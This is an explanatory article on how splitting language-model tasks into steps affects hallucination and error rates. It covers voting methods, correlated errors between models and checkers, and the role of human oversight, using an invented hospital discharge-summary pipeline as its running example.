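# The limits of task decomposition and the role of human oversight in high-stakes AI applications

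## Task decomposition, hallucination and human oversight explained

Task decomposition means splitting a task into smaller steps, solving each one separately and combining the results. In AI systems, a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, handles most of the steps, and engineers call the whole sequence a pipeline. A pipeline can draft medical notes, search case law or check a loan application. Language models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are false statements written as fluently as true ones. Splitting the task can make hallucinations rarer and easier to find, but some still reach the final result. Where a hallucination could injure a patient or lose someone a court case, organisations add human oversight, in which people direct the system, read its output and can correct or stop it.

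### Language models and their errors

Engineers build a language model by adjusting a very large program until it predicts text well. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. To write a reply, it starts from the user's instructions, called the prompt, picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for lay readers, gives the example of a sentence that stops before the year of the Declaration of Independence. Those words can be enough for the model to produce "1776", which it learned from its training text. When the context is not enough, the same procedure still produces fluent text, which may be false.

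Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The researchers argue that simply fitting a model to the statistics of language produces such errors, and that they persist because most tests score a lucky guess above "I don't know".

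A hallucination is a statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its sources but presented as fact. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, uses nearly the same definition. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, calls the first kind of error a failure of factuality, where the text conflicts with the real world, and the second a failure of faithfulness, where the text departs from the source material or the instructions, or contradicts itself. Faithfulness matters a great deal in a hospital. If a patient's record contains nothing about advice to stop smoking, a summary of that record should not report such advice, even if a nurse gave it.

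An example helps to separate the ways an output can be wrong. Suppose a 74-year-old woman goes home on 6 March after treatment for pneumonia. During her stay, the doctors found an irregular heartbeat and started apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. They stopped the ibuprofen she had been taking for her knees because the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding. A model now summarises her record.

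| Kind of error | What the record contains | What the summary contains | How someone could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | No booking for an X-ray | "Chest X-ray booked for 17 April" | Search the record for any basis |
| Misread source | Ibuprofen stopped | "Continue ibuprofen" | Compare the statement with the passage behind it |
| Faulty inference | Seven days of antibiotics, starting on 2 March | "Last day of antibiotics: 10 March" (it should be 8 March) | Redo the calculation |
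| Omission | Kidney blood test due within a week | Nothing about the test | Read the record and look for what is missing |

The invented X-ray, the ibuprofen and the wrong date are all hallucinations. The missing blood test is an omission rather than a hallucination, because the model made no statement about it, and someone who reads only the summary has no sign that anything is missing. Summaries are meant to leave things out, so not every gap is an error. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, counts missing information as an omission only if it was clinically important and necessary for safe and effective care.

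Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of primary care consultations. The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the notes' 12,999 sentences (1.47%). Of these, 43% were fabrications and 30% were negations, which mostly contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. The notes also left out 1,712 sentences that they should have covered, or 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts.

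The doctors labelled an error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Major errors are therefore consequential errors, meaning ones that could change a decision or cause harm. By this standard, 44% of the hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions, and Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. This is true per error, but omissions were so much more common that the notes contained 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. A check for false statements alone would have missed more than three quarters of the major errors.

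These percentages do not generalize well to other settings, because the model dates from 2023 and the team was testing prompts for its own product. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, reports published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

### Where decomposition came from

*AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) gives a simple demonstration of decomposition, in which a model rewrites blunt feedback on a presentation to make it friendly and offer concrete suggestions for each of three problems. A single prompt produced a mostly impersonal paragraph that did not deal properly with all three. A three-step chain using the same model extracted the problems, proposed remedies for each, and then wrote the paragraph. Each step is usually a single model call, and a handoff is the point where one step's output becomes the next step's input. Twenty people tried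 both chains and single prompts on the same underlying model. They got better results with the chain about 82% of the time, and they could read and edit what passed between the steps.

Task decomposition predates language models. Wu, Terry and Cai credit the idea to crowdsourcing, in which clients split a large job into small pieces for many online workers, and early mistakes tended to spoil later stages.

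By 2018, the research organisation Ought had a more ambitious version, called *Factored Cognition*. Ought studied whether many small contributions, from people or machines that don't see the whole problem, can together solve a hard one. In its thought experiment, a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes and 100 assistants of its own, and so on. Ought wanted to know what such a tree of helpers could and could not achieve. Its motive was AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. If people can record their reasoning as many small tasks, a model can learn to imitate those tasks and repeat them at scale.

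OpenAI tried a similar approach on whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). A model summarises short sections of a book, then summarises groups of those summaries, until one summary remains. Someone who doubts a particular fact can trace it back through the earlier summaries to the original page. The summaries matched human quality for about 5% of the books. They often left out important details or missed the broader context, as one might expect when the later steps receive only summaries of the book.

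In 2022 decomposition became a technique anyone could apply by writing prompts, without training a model. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which the model first breaks a problem into easier subproblems, then solves them in order, with each prompt including the answers so far. The paper compares this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning in a single reply. One test, SCAN, requires translating commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. On the version whose test sequences are longer than its training examples, least-to-most prompting scored 99.7% and chain-of-thought prompting 16.2%. On a second task, joining the last letters of twelve words, the scores were 74.0% and 31.8%. In most of the remaining mistakes on that task, the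 model had found the right letters but dropped or duplicated one while joining them.

Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) borrowed the method in *Decomposed Prompting* from software engineering. One prompt splits a task into subtasks and sends each to a separate handler, much as a program calls functions from a library. A handler can be another prompt, a further decomposition or ordinary software such as a search engine. If one performs badly, a developer can test it alone and replace it without changing the rest.

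### The main forms of decomposition

Designs differ in who chooses the steps. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) surveys the options. A human designer can fix the steps in advance, which suits work with a known procedure. The model then has no planning to do, results vary less, and the designer can insert a check wherever models are known to be weak. The drawback is that an unusual case goes through the same steps as any other. The model can instead plan the steps for each case, as in least-to-most prompting. This is more flexible, but the model may skip a necessary step or add an irrelevant one. Many systems combine the two, with people setting the outline (for instance, "find documents, then answer") and the model filling in the details. Steps can also run in parallel, with a final step that merges the results.

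The other big difference between methods is what each step receives, which can range from the original material and all earlier results to only the previous step's output. Least-to-most prompting is near the first extreme because each step receives all earlier answers. In decomposed prompting, a handler receives only its own subquestion, though the planning prompt keeps the original question throughout.

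Re-grounding, which means giving the later steps the original problem as well, can matter more than the steps themselves. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran four-step pipelines on mathematics problems and varied only whether they used re-grounding. In the most extreme of their main comparisons, a model solved 15.0% of the problems without re-grounding and 55.5% with it. The same model solved 79.5% in a single call without decomposition.

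### Why small steps looked safer

One benefit people expected from breaking a task into small steps was reliability. A model that does badly on a broad task may do well on a narrow one, so a chain of narrow tasks might succeed where a single prompt fails. Whether it does depends partly on the number of steps, since each one adds another chance of error.

The other benefit of decomposition was that people could inspect each step. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts trusting a system because of its track record with trusting it because people understand what each part does and why the parts together should work. Engineers could trust the James Webb Space Telescope in the second way before it had ever unfolded in space. Understanding is the only option when results arrive too late to learn from, as with forecasts decades ahead, and it is the better option when getting feedback would mean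 injuring patients. But this argument only works if each step makes sense on its own. Ought warned that tuning a whole system for its final score gradually destroys that property, because the parts stop doing what their names suggest.

In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, a system that divided the work among several model agents had a mean hallucination rate of 20.6%, compared with 33.6% for a single model. The omission rate was also lower, at 24.5% compared with 38.5%. These are real improvements, but the system still made far too many errors to leave its output unchecked.

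Asgari and colleagues got the opposite result when they added a step that extracted short facts from the transcript before GPT-4 wrote the note. Compared with a structured prompt that produced the note directly, major hallucinations over 25 notes rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. They dropped the design. A plausible explanation is that short facts lose the context that connected them, though the study did not test this. It used one older model and few notes, so it does not show that extraction always increases errors. It does show that a step that seems sensible can increase them, and that a team needs measurements to find out whether it has.

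### High stakes and human oversight

An application is high-stakes when an uncorrected error could do serious harm, and more so when the harm is hard to undo or falls on people who had no say in using the system. A phone call may fix a wrong clinic time, but a bleed caused by two drugs that should not be taken together may do permanent harm. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented cases that they believed were real. They had chosen to rely on the tool and could have looked the cases up, whereas a patient with a wrong medicine list usually had no say in using the tool and could not have checked the list.

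Asgari and colleagues grade clinical harm on a five-point scale that combines severity, the prospect of recovery and the number of patients affected. A severe injury to one patient gets the middle grade if recovery is expected soon. If it isn't, the injury gets the next grade up, the same as a single death. The same lasting injury to several patients gets the highest grade. The number of patients matters especially for automated systems, because one faulty prompt can repeat the same error in every case that uses it.

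Human oversight means all the ways people direct, review, correct or stop an AI system. Human review is the part of oversight in which a person examines a particular output. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and judge it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient is doing review. A designer who monitors performance over many cases and retrains the system when it declines is also overseeing it, as is a compliance officer who can order that retraining.

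A hospital needs people to check individual leaflets and people to monitor error rates over time. A pharmacist who removes ibuprofen from one leaflet protects one patient, but the same mistake may recur unless someone collects the corrections and fixes the cause. Someone who studies monthly error rates finds the mistake too late to help the patient who has already received the leaflet. Gaube and colleagues also warn about giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it.

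Routing is the rule that determines which cases go to a person and which pass automatically. The catch rate is the share of errors that a check or a reviewer finds, and remaining errors are those still in the output after all checks and reviews. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, is one reason a reviewer's catch rate can be lower than people assume.

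### A hospital pipeline as an example

Real hospitals are working on systems of this kind. For example, *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* describes how Ghent University Hospital had experts assess discharge letter summaries written by the model GPT-4o. The hospital below, its patients and all its figures are invented.

The system drafts 1,000 discharge summaries a day. A discharge summary tells the patient and the family doctor what happened in hospital, which medicines to take and what has to happen next. The designers fixed five steps in advance, and a language model carries out each one. In this first version, each step after the first receives only the previous step's output.

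| Step | What it produces | For the 74-year-old patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract facts from the record | A list of diagnoses, results, medicines and instructions | Pneumonia, irregular heartbeat, ibuprofen stopped, kidney test ordered |
| 2. Reconcile the medicines | One list that settles the differences between home and ward prescriptions | Start apixaban, stop ibuprofen, finish the antibiotics |
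| 3. Work out doses and follow-up dates | Amounts, times and deadlines | Antibiotics until 8 March, kidney test by 13 March |
| 4. Write the summary | A letter for the family doctor | The hospital stay and the plan in clinical language |
| 5. Edit it for the patient | A version in everyday language | What to take, what to avoid and when to have the blood test |

Suppose step 1 copies ibuprofen from the list of medicines the patient took at home but misses the later note that the doctors stopped it. Step 2 then has no basis for removing the drug, and step 3 adds a dose. Every step after the first does its own job correctly, yet by step 5 the patient has a clear, friendly leaflet that tells her to keep taking ibuprofen with her new apixaban.

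## Calculating how errors add up over many steps

The ibuprofen error began in step 1, but any of the five steps can introduce an error. To estimate how many of the day's 1,000 summaries contain an error, the hospital needs to know how often each step fails. Suppose each step, given correct input, makes a consequential error in 1% of cases.

### The product rule

Step 1 gets 990 of the 1,000 summaries right. Step 2 gets 99% of those right, which leaves 980, and the remaining steps reduce that to 970, then 961, then 951. About 49 summaries a day therefore contain a consequential error.

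If a pipeline has n steps and each is right with probability p, independently of the others, all of them are right with probability pⁿ. Here that is 0.99⁵, or 0.951. If the steps have different error rates, we multiply each step's probability of being right. A pipeline with a 3% error rate in one step and 0.5% in each of the other four also produces 49 wrong summaries, so it hardly matters how the errors are spread over the steps.

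Under this rule, even a low error rate per step makes long pipelines unreliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when each step is 99% reliable, the chance of a run without errors falls below one half at 69 steps. At 1,000 steps, it is about 0.004%. The rule also shows how reliable each step must be to meet a given target. If the hospital will accept one wrong summary in 1,000, each of its five steps may fail only about once in 5,000 cases.

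### When the rule is too gloomy or too hopeful

The product rule assumes that an error at any step makes the final result wrong. But a later step may correct the error, or the error may not matter. The hospital's 1% rate covers only errors that matter, and a team that used the rate of all errors would overestimate how many results are wrong. If later steps corrected half of the errors from steps 1 to 4, about 30 summaries a day would be wrong instead of 49.

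*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) compares the rule with real results by testing agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software, on long workflows where later segments depend on earlier ones. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments individually, so the rule predicts that it would complete about 35% of 20-segment chains. It completed 72.7%, as if each segment had failed 1.6% of the time instead of 5.1%. *APIFlow-Bench* attributes part of this gap to the grading, which covered only the final result and the earlier checks that later work depended on, but the rest was probably real competence.

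The rule can also be too optimistic, because one error can cause others. *OrchestraBench* (2026) measured how far errors spread through pipelines of different lengths. The average spread of errors of meaning rose from 0.93 at depth three to 4.67 at depth seven. Faults in software tools did not spread, perhaps because a failed tool call is easier to notice than a plausible false statement.

The 74-year-old patient counts only once among the 49, although her ibuprofen error affects all five steps. Errors that cause other errors therefore make each wrong summary worse without necessarily increasing the number of wrong summaries. They do increase it when a pipeline relies on later steps to correct earlier errors. A 2025 study summarised by Cognizant, a technology company, found that a model tends to make more errors after its first, though explicit reasoning can help it backtrack. Error rates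 measured on clean inputs will then be too low for steps that receive faulty ones.

A more general version of the rule replaces the constant p with a separate probability for each step: the chance that it succeeds if every earlier step has succeeded. Multiplying these probabilities gives the right answer even when the steps depend on each other, but someone has to measure them in the running pipeline. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes a simple model with three rates: how often errors arise, how often the system recovers from them, and how often they turn into failures. In this model, success over long runs depends mainly on the recovery rate.

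### Voting on every step

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that splitting a task is worthwhile only if a long context is a greater burden than the handoffs. But splitting also lets a system repeat each small step several times and compare the answers.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, MAKER, that takes this idea to its limit by giving each model call a single step. MAKER samples answers to that step until one has k more votes than any other, then moves on. It also discards any response that is too long or in the wrong format, since both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

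To calculate how well the voting works, the researchers assume the worst case, in which every wrong sample gives the same wrong answer. Let p be the probability that a sample is right. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones and the new one has k more wrong votes than right ones, so the original is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. This is true of every such pair of sequences, so the same number gives the odds that the right answer wins. The probability that it wins is therefore

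1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the probability that it wins at all s steps is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With p = 0.99, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99 to 1 for k = 1, and each further vote of lead multiplies them by 99. Over a million steps this gives:

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Chance that all million steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
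| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

By the same formula, requiring a lead of two votes at each of the five steps would cut the hospital's wrong summaries from 49 a day to about one every two days. This assumes that the model's errors are independent from one sample to the next, but a confusing patient record may mislead the model every time.

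### Why small steps keep the cost down

If p = 0.99, a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger for the same chance of success. The required lead, k, therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) samples on average, which is 4.1 when k = 4. The total number of samples therefore grows as s log s, only slightly faster than the number of steps.

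Total cost grows exponentially with the number of moves each call makes. If each call makes m moves instead of one, two responses count as the same vote only if all m moves match, and the chance that a response gets them all right is pᵐ. As m grows, most responses contain an error, and because the errors fall in different places, few responses agree. For a given lead, the total cost rises by a factor of 1/pᵐ⁻¹. With p = 0.99, calls of 100 moves cost 2.7 times as much in total as calls of one move, and calls of 1,000 moves cost about 23,000 times as much.

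### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually managed five or six disks, or up to 63 moves, before their success rate dropped to zero. The researchers used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves.

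The researchers first estimated error rates and costs for several models on a sample of steps. The cheapest proprietary choice for the whole task was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that answers without extended reasoning. Each call received the strategy, the current disk positions and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The model's error rate was well below 1% per step, so k = 3 was enough to meet the target of a 95% chance of a perfect run, and MAKER got every move right.

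Discarding bad responses mattered more than one would expect from the average error rate. Responses longer than about 700 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly one in 1,000 for shorter ones. In one long response, the model tried to move a disk that lay under another, then repeatedly contradicted itself until it reached the length limit. Such responses were too rare to change the overall error rate much, but they tended to occur at the same steps, where wrong votes can combine to win. When the researchers accepted long responses and repaired badly formatted ones, they found far more steps where the first two votes were both wrong than independent errors would produce.

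Even with these precautions, step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In the two wrong answers shown in the paper, the model mistook the bottom disk of a peg for the top one and moved disk 13 instead. The right answer eventually won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew extra samples. They found no apparent reason why this step was so much harder than the rest.

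### What the result depends on

Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The hospital's pipeline meets the same conditions only in part:

| Condition | Towers of Hanoi | Hospital pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Someone supplies the method | Every prompt contained the full strategy | Designers fixed the steps, but reconciling medicines takes clinical judgement |
| The right answer is the likeliest one at every step | True throughout, even at step 10,241 | Doubtful where a record is ambiguous or contradicts itself |
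| Software can tell whether two answers match | Each answer was a move and a list of disks | Easy for a date or a dose, hard for a letter |
| Errors are nearly independent | In two runs over 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong twice | One misleading note can produce the same error in every sample |

The third step of the hospital's pipeline, which works out doses and dates, is most like the puzzle. Counting seven days from 2 March has one right answer, and software can compare the results or do the calculation itself. The fourth step writes a letter, and two good letters will differ in almost every sentence, so a vote that requires identical answers would never finish.

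Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which the model decomposes the problem itself. It splits a problem in two, splits the parts again, and votes on both the splits and the answers. With gpt-4.1-mini, it solved all of the five-digit multiplication problems in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This version doesn't need a supplied strategy, but the multiplication problems it was tested on still have a single right answer.

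### Follow-ups on other tasks

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the method on a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces swap sides along a row of cells. Each call again received the strategy and made a single move. With o4-mini, the method failed beyond n = 11, which takes 143 moves, even with voting that required a lead of three. Most steps had almost no errors, but at n = 12 and above the model was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. It typically miscounted a long row of identical pieces and returned a board with one piece missing. Once p falls below one half, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

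How errors are distributed across steps matters a great deal for voting but hardly matters for the product rule. With voting, a model that is 99% right at every step can finish a million steps, while one with a better average can fail within 200 if its errors are concentrated on a single step.

Pushkin and Abbé partly solved the problem by giving the model more context. When the first votes disagreed, their system asked the model to predict eight moves ahead from the current position and from the one before it, then compared the predictions for the disputed move. This let o4-mini solve the puzzle up to n = 13, or 195 moves, using nearly five times as many tokens as plain voting. It doesn't help on a hard step when the first votes agree on a wrong answer, because the system accepts a unanimous vote without looking ahead.

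*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar design to invoices, customer support tickets and contracts. The researchers, from the software company Lyzr, report that voting among five samples cut the error rate per action from 5% to 0.11%, and that adding up to eight more samples in disputed cases cut it to 3.4 per million. Confirming a rate that low would take checks on about a million actions. With the correlation of 0.08 reported between different model families, the paper's own formula for correlated errors allows an error rate of up to about 0.4%, more than a thousand times the reported rate. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the models share.

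Different models share many errors on tasks that call for judgement. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models decide how betting questions about real events had turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong in 77% of cases, and when Llama was wrong, GPT-4o was wrong in 63%. If their errors were independent, both figures would be about 18%, and a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. Because the models shared errors, voting improved accuracy by less than this.

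Free text adds the problem of deciding which answers agree. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) grouped answers by similarity of meaning and chose from the largest group. With 32 samples, this raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 59% to 67.5%. Open-ended writing improved by only a fraction of a point on a ten-point scale, and long factual answers did not measurably improve. A discharge letter is more like the long factual answers than the mathematics problems.

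### How consistent current models are

The models in most of these experiments are no longer the best available. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four similar variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average fell to 86%.

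The fall would have been larger if errors were independent, because a model that is right 97% of the time would then get 16 tries in a row right only about 60% of the time. The smaller fall shows that errors cluster on particular questions, which models get wrong repeatedly while getting others right every time. This makes the models more consistent than the product rule predicts, but it also makes voting less effective. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, was right on 97.8% of single tries and got at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of questions, so even a perfect judge choosing among its four answers would have raised its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

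These rates do not apply to ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers also came from misreading images, which a text-only pipeline would not do. But the pattern of repeated errors is relevant to any system that relies on asking a model the same question again.

Changing the question may help more than repeating it. When one of the 12 best models had any failures in a family of four variants, it usually had trouble with only one and answered the other three correctly every time. Meyerson and colleagues likewise suggest rewording the prompt between votes. The exam does not test rewording directly, since its variants change details of the question and sometimes the answer. Switching to another model is less certain to help. Pushkin and Abbé found that models struggled with largely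 different steps of their puzzle, but in one of the exam's families, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

The hospital most needs to know what share of errors recurs in every sample. Suppose half of each step's 1% error rate comes from records that the model misreads every time, and voting removes all the other errors. Wrong summaries then fall from 49 a day to about 25, and more votes cannot reduce them further.

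## Why some hallucinations survive any division of the task

When a model makes the same mistake every time it reads a record, voting cannot correct it, but a better division of the task sometimes can, because the model may find a note when asked a narrow question that it missed when asked a broad one. However, splitting a task cannot by itself guarantee an output free of hallucinations if some step needs a fact or a judgement that its input lacks and there is no independent way to check the result.

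### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises, and each is true of some systems and false of others.

1. *A step needs a fact or a judgement that its input does not contain.* This is false of Towers of Hanoi, because every prompt in the MAKER experiment contained the strategy and the position of the disks, and the next move followed from them. It is true of a discharge letter whenever the record has a gap, or contradicts itself so that someone has to judge which entry is right.
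2. *The step produces a statement anyway.* This is false if the system may write "not recorded" and leave the matter open.
3. *Splitting adds no information.* The steps can rearrange what is in the record and add what the model learned in training, but neither contains this patient's weight if nobody wrote it down. A step that searches a pharmacy's database does add information. The gain then comes from the database, though, and a single call with the same access would have it too.
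4. *No independent check covers the statement.* A check is independent if its errors have nothing to do with the step's errors, which usually means that it uses other information or another method. A pharmacist who phones the patient is independent of the record. A second model that reads the same record is independent only in part.

If all four premises hold, a false statement can reach the patient however finely the designers divide the task. Such statements may be rare, but a pipeline that is right in 999 cases out of 1,000 could still be wrong in the next one. Supplying the missing fact does not make a step safe either, because a model can misread its input.

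### Missing facts and repeated errors

Suppose step 3 needs the patient's weight to calculate a dose, but nobody recorded it. A model trained on many similar letters can produce a plausible dose for a typical 74-year-old, and steps 4 and 5 will turn it into clear instructions. Re-grounding doesn't help, because the weight is missing from the original record too.

Some errors cannot be detected from the text alone because it lacks the information that would reveal them. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Nobody could find the mistake from just the question and the answer. Similarly, a doctor may list a patient's medicines without knowing that she buys aspirin at the supermarket. A summary that presents the list as complete is false, although it matches the record.

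An error can also survive when the answer is in the record. Say that a printed table of medicines includes ibuprofen and a later note stops it. The model follows the table in 60% of samples and the note in 40%. If a vote requires a lead of k, the formula for voting gives the right answer a chance of 1 / (1 + 1.5ᵏ):

| Required lead (k) | Chance that the right answer wins | Average number of samples |
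|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1 |
| 3 | 23% | 8 |
| 5 | 12% | 19 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 48 |

The hospital would pay for 48 calls instead of one and almost always get the wrong answer. A reviewer could easily mistake that answer's ten-vote lead for strong evidence that it is correct.

The calculation assumes that all the wrong samples agree. If the other 60% were split among several errors, each much rarer than the right answer, the right answer would usually win. A team therefore has to know which errors a step makes as well as how many. A prompt that asks specifically about stopped medicines might raise the share of right answers from 40% to above 50%, and voting would then help, but someone has to notice the problem before writing that prompt.

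### Wrong questions and misleading combinations

Sometimes the error is in the plan. Suppose step 2 is to list the medicines the patient took at home and on the ward. A correct list includes a sleeping tablet that the nurses gave her only for her nights in hospital, so the leaflet includes an instruction to keep taking it. A stronger model or more votes at step 2 would not remove the tablet, because it belongs on the list the designers asked for. They should have asked for the medicines she needs to take from now on.

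Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, model mathematically how a badly chosen question affects later steps. Each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − γα and adds some random noise. Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how far the step moves the current answer, and α, between −1 and 1, is how well the question targets the remaining error. With γ = 0.5, perfectly targeted questions (α = 1) halve the error at every step, leaving about 6% after four steps. Irrelevant questions (α = 0) leave it unchanged, and misleading ones (α = −0.5) increase it by a quarter each time, to 2.4 times its original size after four steps. Answering the questions more carefully reduces only the noise.

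The researchers then had models work out hidden rules of chess, card and dice games from short records of play. On one hidden chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, succeeded 55% to 65% of the time, while models that reasoned step by step before answering succeeded less than 25% of the time. Newer models have replaced all of these, and guessing the rules of a game is very different from writing a discharge letter. Still, the experiment is a clear case of extra steps making the answer worse.

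An error can also arise when every step succeeds. Suppose the letter to the family doctor says, "She developed an irregular heartbeat. We stopped her ibuprofen." Both sentences are true, but together they suggest that ibuprofen disturbed her heartbeat. The real reason for stopping it was the risk of bleeding with apixaban. A family doctor who finds her heartbeat normal in April might restart the ibuprofen for her knees. A check that compares each sentence with the record would find nothing wrong, because the reader infers the false statement.

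Decomposition makes this kind of error more likely if an early step reduces the record to separate facts and drops words such as "because" and "after". This may have happened when Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 write notes from extracted facts.

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) suggests that reasoning about causes and sequences is a common weakness in models. The study tested 11 models on seven medical tasks, and physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or time rather than to gaps in knowledge. In one of the study's case reports, for example, a model listed events that had happened together as if one had followed the other. The percentages cover both plain sequence errors and misleading combinations, and they are shares of the remaining hallucinations, not error rates.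 The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was more than 97% accurate when it reasoned step by step.

Training on more medical text does not seem to solve the problem. In the same study, the median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for general-purpose models and 51.3% for models specialised in medicine.

### A checker that makes the same mistakes

A second model could check the leaflet against the record. But if it also follows the printed table rather than the later note, it will approve the ibuprofen. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. The share of false claims that both models accept is

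p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

One model might accept 5% of false claims and another 10%. If their errors were independent, 0.5% of false claims would get past both. With a correlation of 0.25, the average the researchers measured between models' written answers, 2.1% would. The second model would still catch 90% of all false claims, but only 57% of those the first model accepted. If the same were true of the hospital's 49 wrong summaries a day, about 21 would pass the check instead of five.

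The experiments covered 15 models and five sets of claims, and both models in a pair judged the same fixed statements. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model checks text that another has written, as the hospital's checker would.

Engineers often choose a checker from a different developer, hoping it will make different errors. When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another way of reading the activity it was slightly higher. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A team would therefore do better to measure how often a particular pair accepts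 the same false claims than to assume that models from different developers will make different errors.

Measuring this normally takes a set of claims with known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues show that a team can find some shared errors without one. The team asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is below 72 and whether 61 is above 72. If both models accept both claims, each is wrong about one of them. In the models' written answers, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the data. It cannot expose the rest, because both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which is as consistent as answering correctly. For example, two models that both follow the printed table would consistently answer that the patient should take ibuprofen.

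### How often models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but one pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

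More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and size. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but a second strong model is less likely to catch those that remain. Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

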